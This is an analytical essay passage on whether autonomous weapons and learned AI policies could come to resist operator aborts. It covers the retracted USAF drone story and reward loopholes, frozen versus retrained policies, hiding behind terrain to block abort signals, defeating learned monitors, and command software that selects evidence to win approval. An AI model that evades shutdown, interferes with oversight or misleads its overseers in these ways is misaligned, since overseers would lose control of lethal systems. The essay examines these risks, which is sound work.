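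Training that ignores interruptions also has a drawback. In Langlois and Everitt's third simulated environment, an agent could drink whisky, which earned a small reward but made its later moves partly random. Agents trained with the rules that led them to leave the off switch alone also drank the whisky, because those rules did not account for anything that interfered with the agent's actions. A munition trained this way might likewise fail to account for a damaged control surface.

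Orseau and Armstrong treat a policy frozen before fielding as the easy case, because designers can train it to do the task well, add the interruption mechanism afterwards and stop the learning, so that it can't learn from aborts in the field. But freezing preserves whatever the policy learned earlier. If simulated operators aborted attacks during training and the learning rule took those aborts into account, the fielded munition may already dive early. Freezing also lasts only until the next retraining, so a supplier who retrains a policy on combat records every two weeks lets real aborts influence it.

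### The drone that attacked its operator

The best-known story of a weapon resisting its operator describes a test that never took place. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told the story at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. According to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*, he described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites but needed a human's final approval to attack. When the operator refused some attacks, the drone killed the operator to get its points. The trainers deducted points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to stop it.

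The Society published a correction on June 2, according to PolitiFact. Hamilton had told the Society that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run such an experiment, though he still considered the outcome plausible. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that any such simulation had taken place.

The story shows well how hard it is to patch a reward, since the trainers close one loophole and the drone finds another. It is less convincing as a description of a weapon, because a drone that needed approval for each attack couldn't have attacked the operator without it, and with the operator dead it would never get approval again. Killing the operator helps the drone only if silence counts as permission, as in management by exception, or if nothing outside the policy enforces the approval requirement.

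The War Zone also asked why the designers would deduct points for attacking friendly forces when they could have blocked such attacks entirely, and whether the test had included a separate kill switch. The simulator would also have needed to include the operator and the tower as things the drone could destroy. The drone would then have had to hit them through trial and error often enough for the policy to learn that doing so increased its score.

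*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) nevertheless lists a "stop button problem" among the risks of these weapons. In its scenario, commanders try to recall a unit as a conflict calms down, but the unit keeps operating because the recall contradicts its objective to "defend at all costs". The paper offers no experimental evidence for this, and the scenario assumes a system that can interpret an order, compare it with its mission and disregard it.

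### What a narrow recognizer lacks, and what could change that

Most learned functions in today's weapons have no way to resist an abort. Engineers usually train a recognizer on labelled pictures, so aborts play no part in its training. The recognizer has no model of its operator, and its output can't affect a separate interlock on the firing circuit. The same limits apply to a tracker that keeps a crosshair on a truck. An error in either can cause a wrongful attack, but neither can predict an abort and prevent it.

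According to Riedl, an agent would need sufficient sensors, sufficient means of acting on the world, and learning that continues during operation to learn to disable a kill switch. A frozen recognizer lacks the last two. Clark similarly argues that two agents with the same goal can pose very different risks if only one is good at modelling the people who control it.

This reply answers the worry well for recognizers and trackers, but less well for a policy that controls the approach and the moment of attack. The munition that learned to dive early needed only control of its timing and a reward that scored aborts as zero, not a model of its operator. Other abilities would weaken the reply further.

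A policy that plans could find ways around an abort that it never tried in training, because it predicts the results of its actions before taking them. If its model of the world includes the data link, it could calculate that flying behind a hill would block the abort signal and lead to more completed attacks. Testers would then have to examine what the planner can predict as well as what it did in past tests.

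Freezing a policy's weights would normally prevent it from adapting to aborts in the field, but memory would let it adapt during a mission. After three approaches from the south have ended in aborts, for example, it might try the north, though this could be harmless.

Some general-purpose AI models, which can plan and use memory, have resisted shutdown in experiments. But in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) considers the evidence limited and notes that clearer instructions can remove the behaviour.

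A policy would affect operator abort most directly if it controlled communications. A policy that chooses when to transmit, which relay to use or what video to send also influences whether the operator sees a mistake in time. A policy can influence an automatic monitor too if the monitor is also learned. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter on its actions.

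Command software could influence whether officers stop a strike, even without controlling a weapon. If its designers rewarded it for each strike that officers approved, it could learn to show the officers evidence that gets quick approval and leave out the rest. The officers could still stop any strike, but they would see less reason to.
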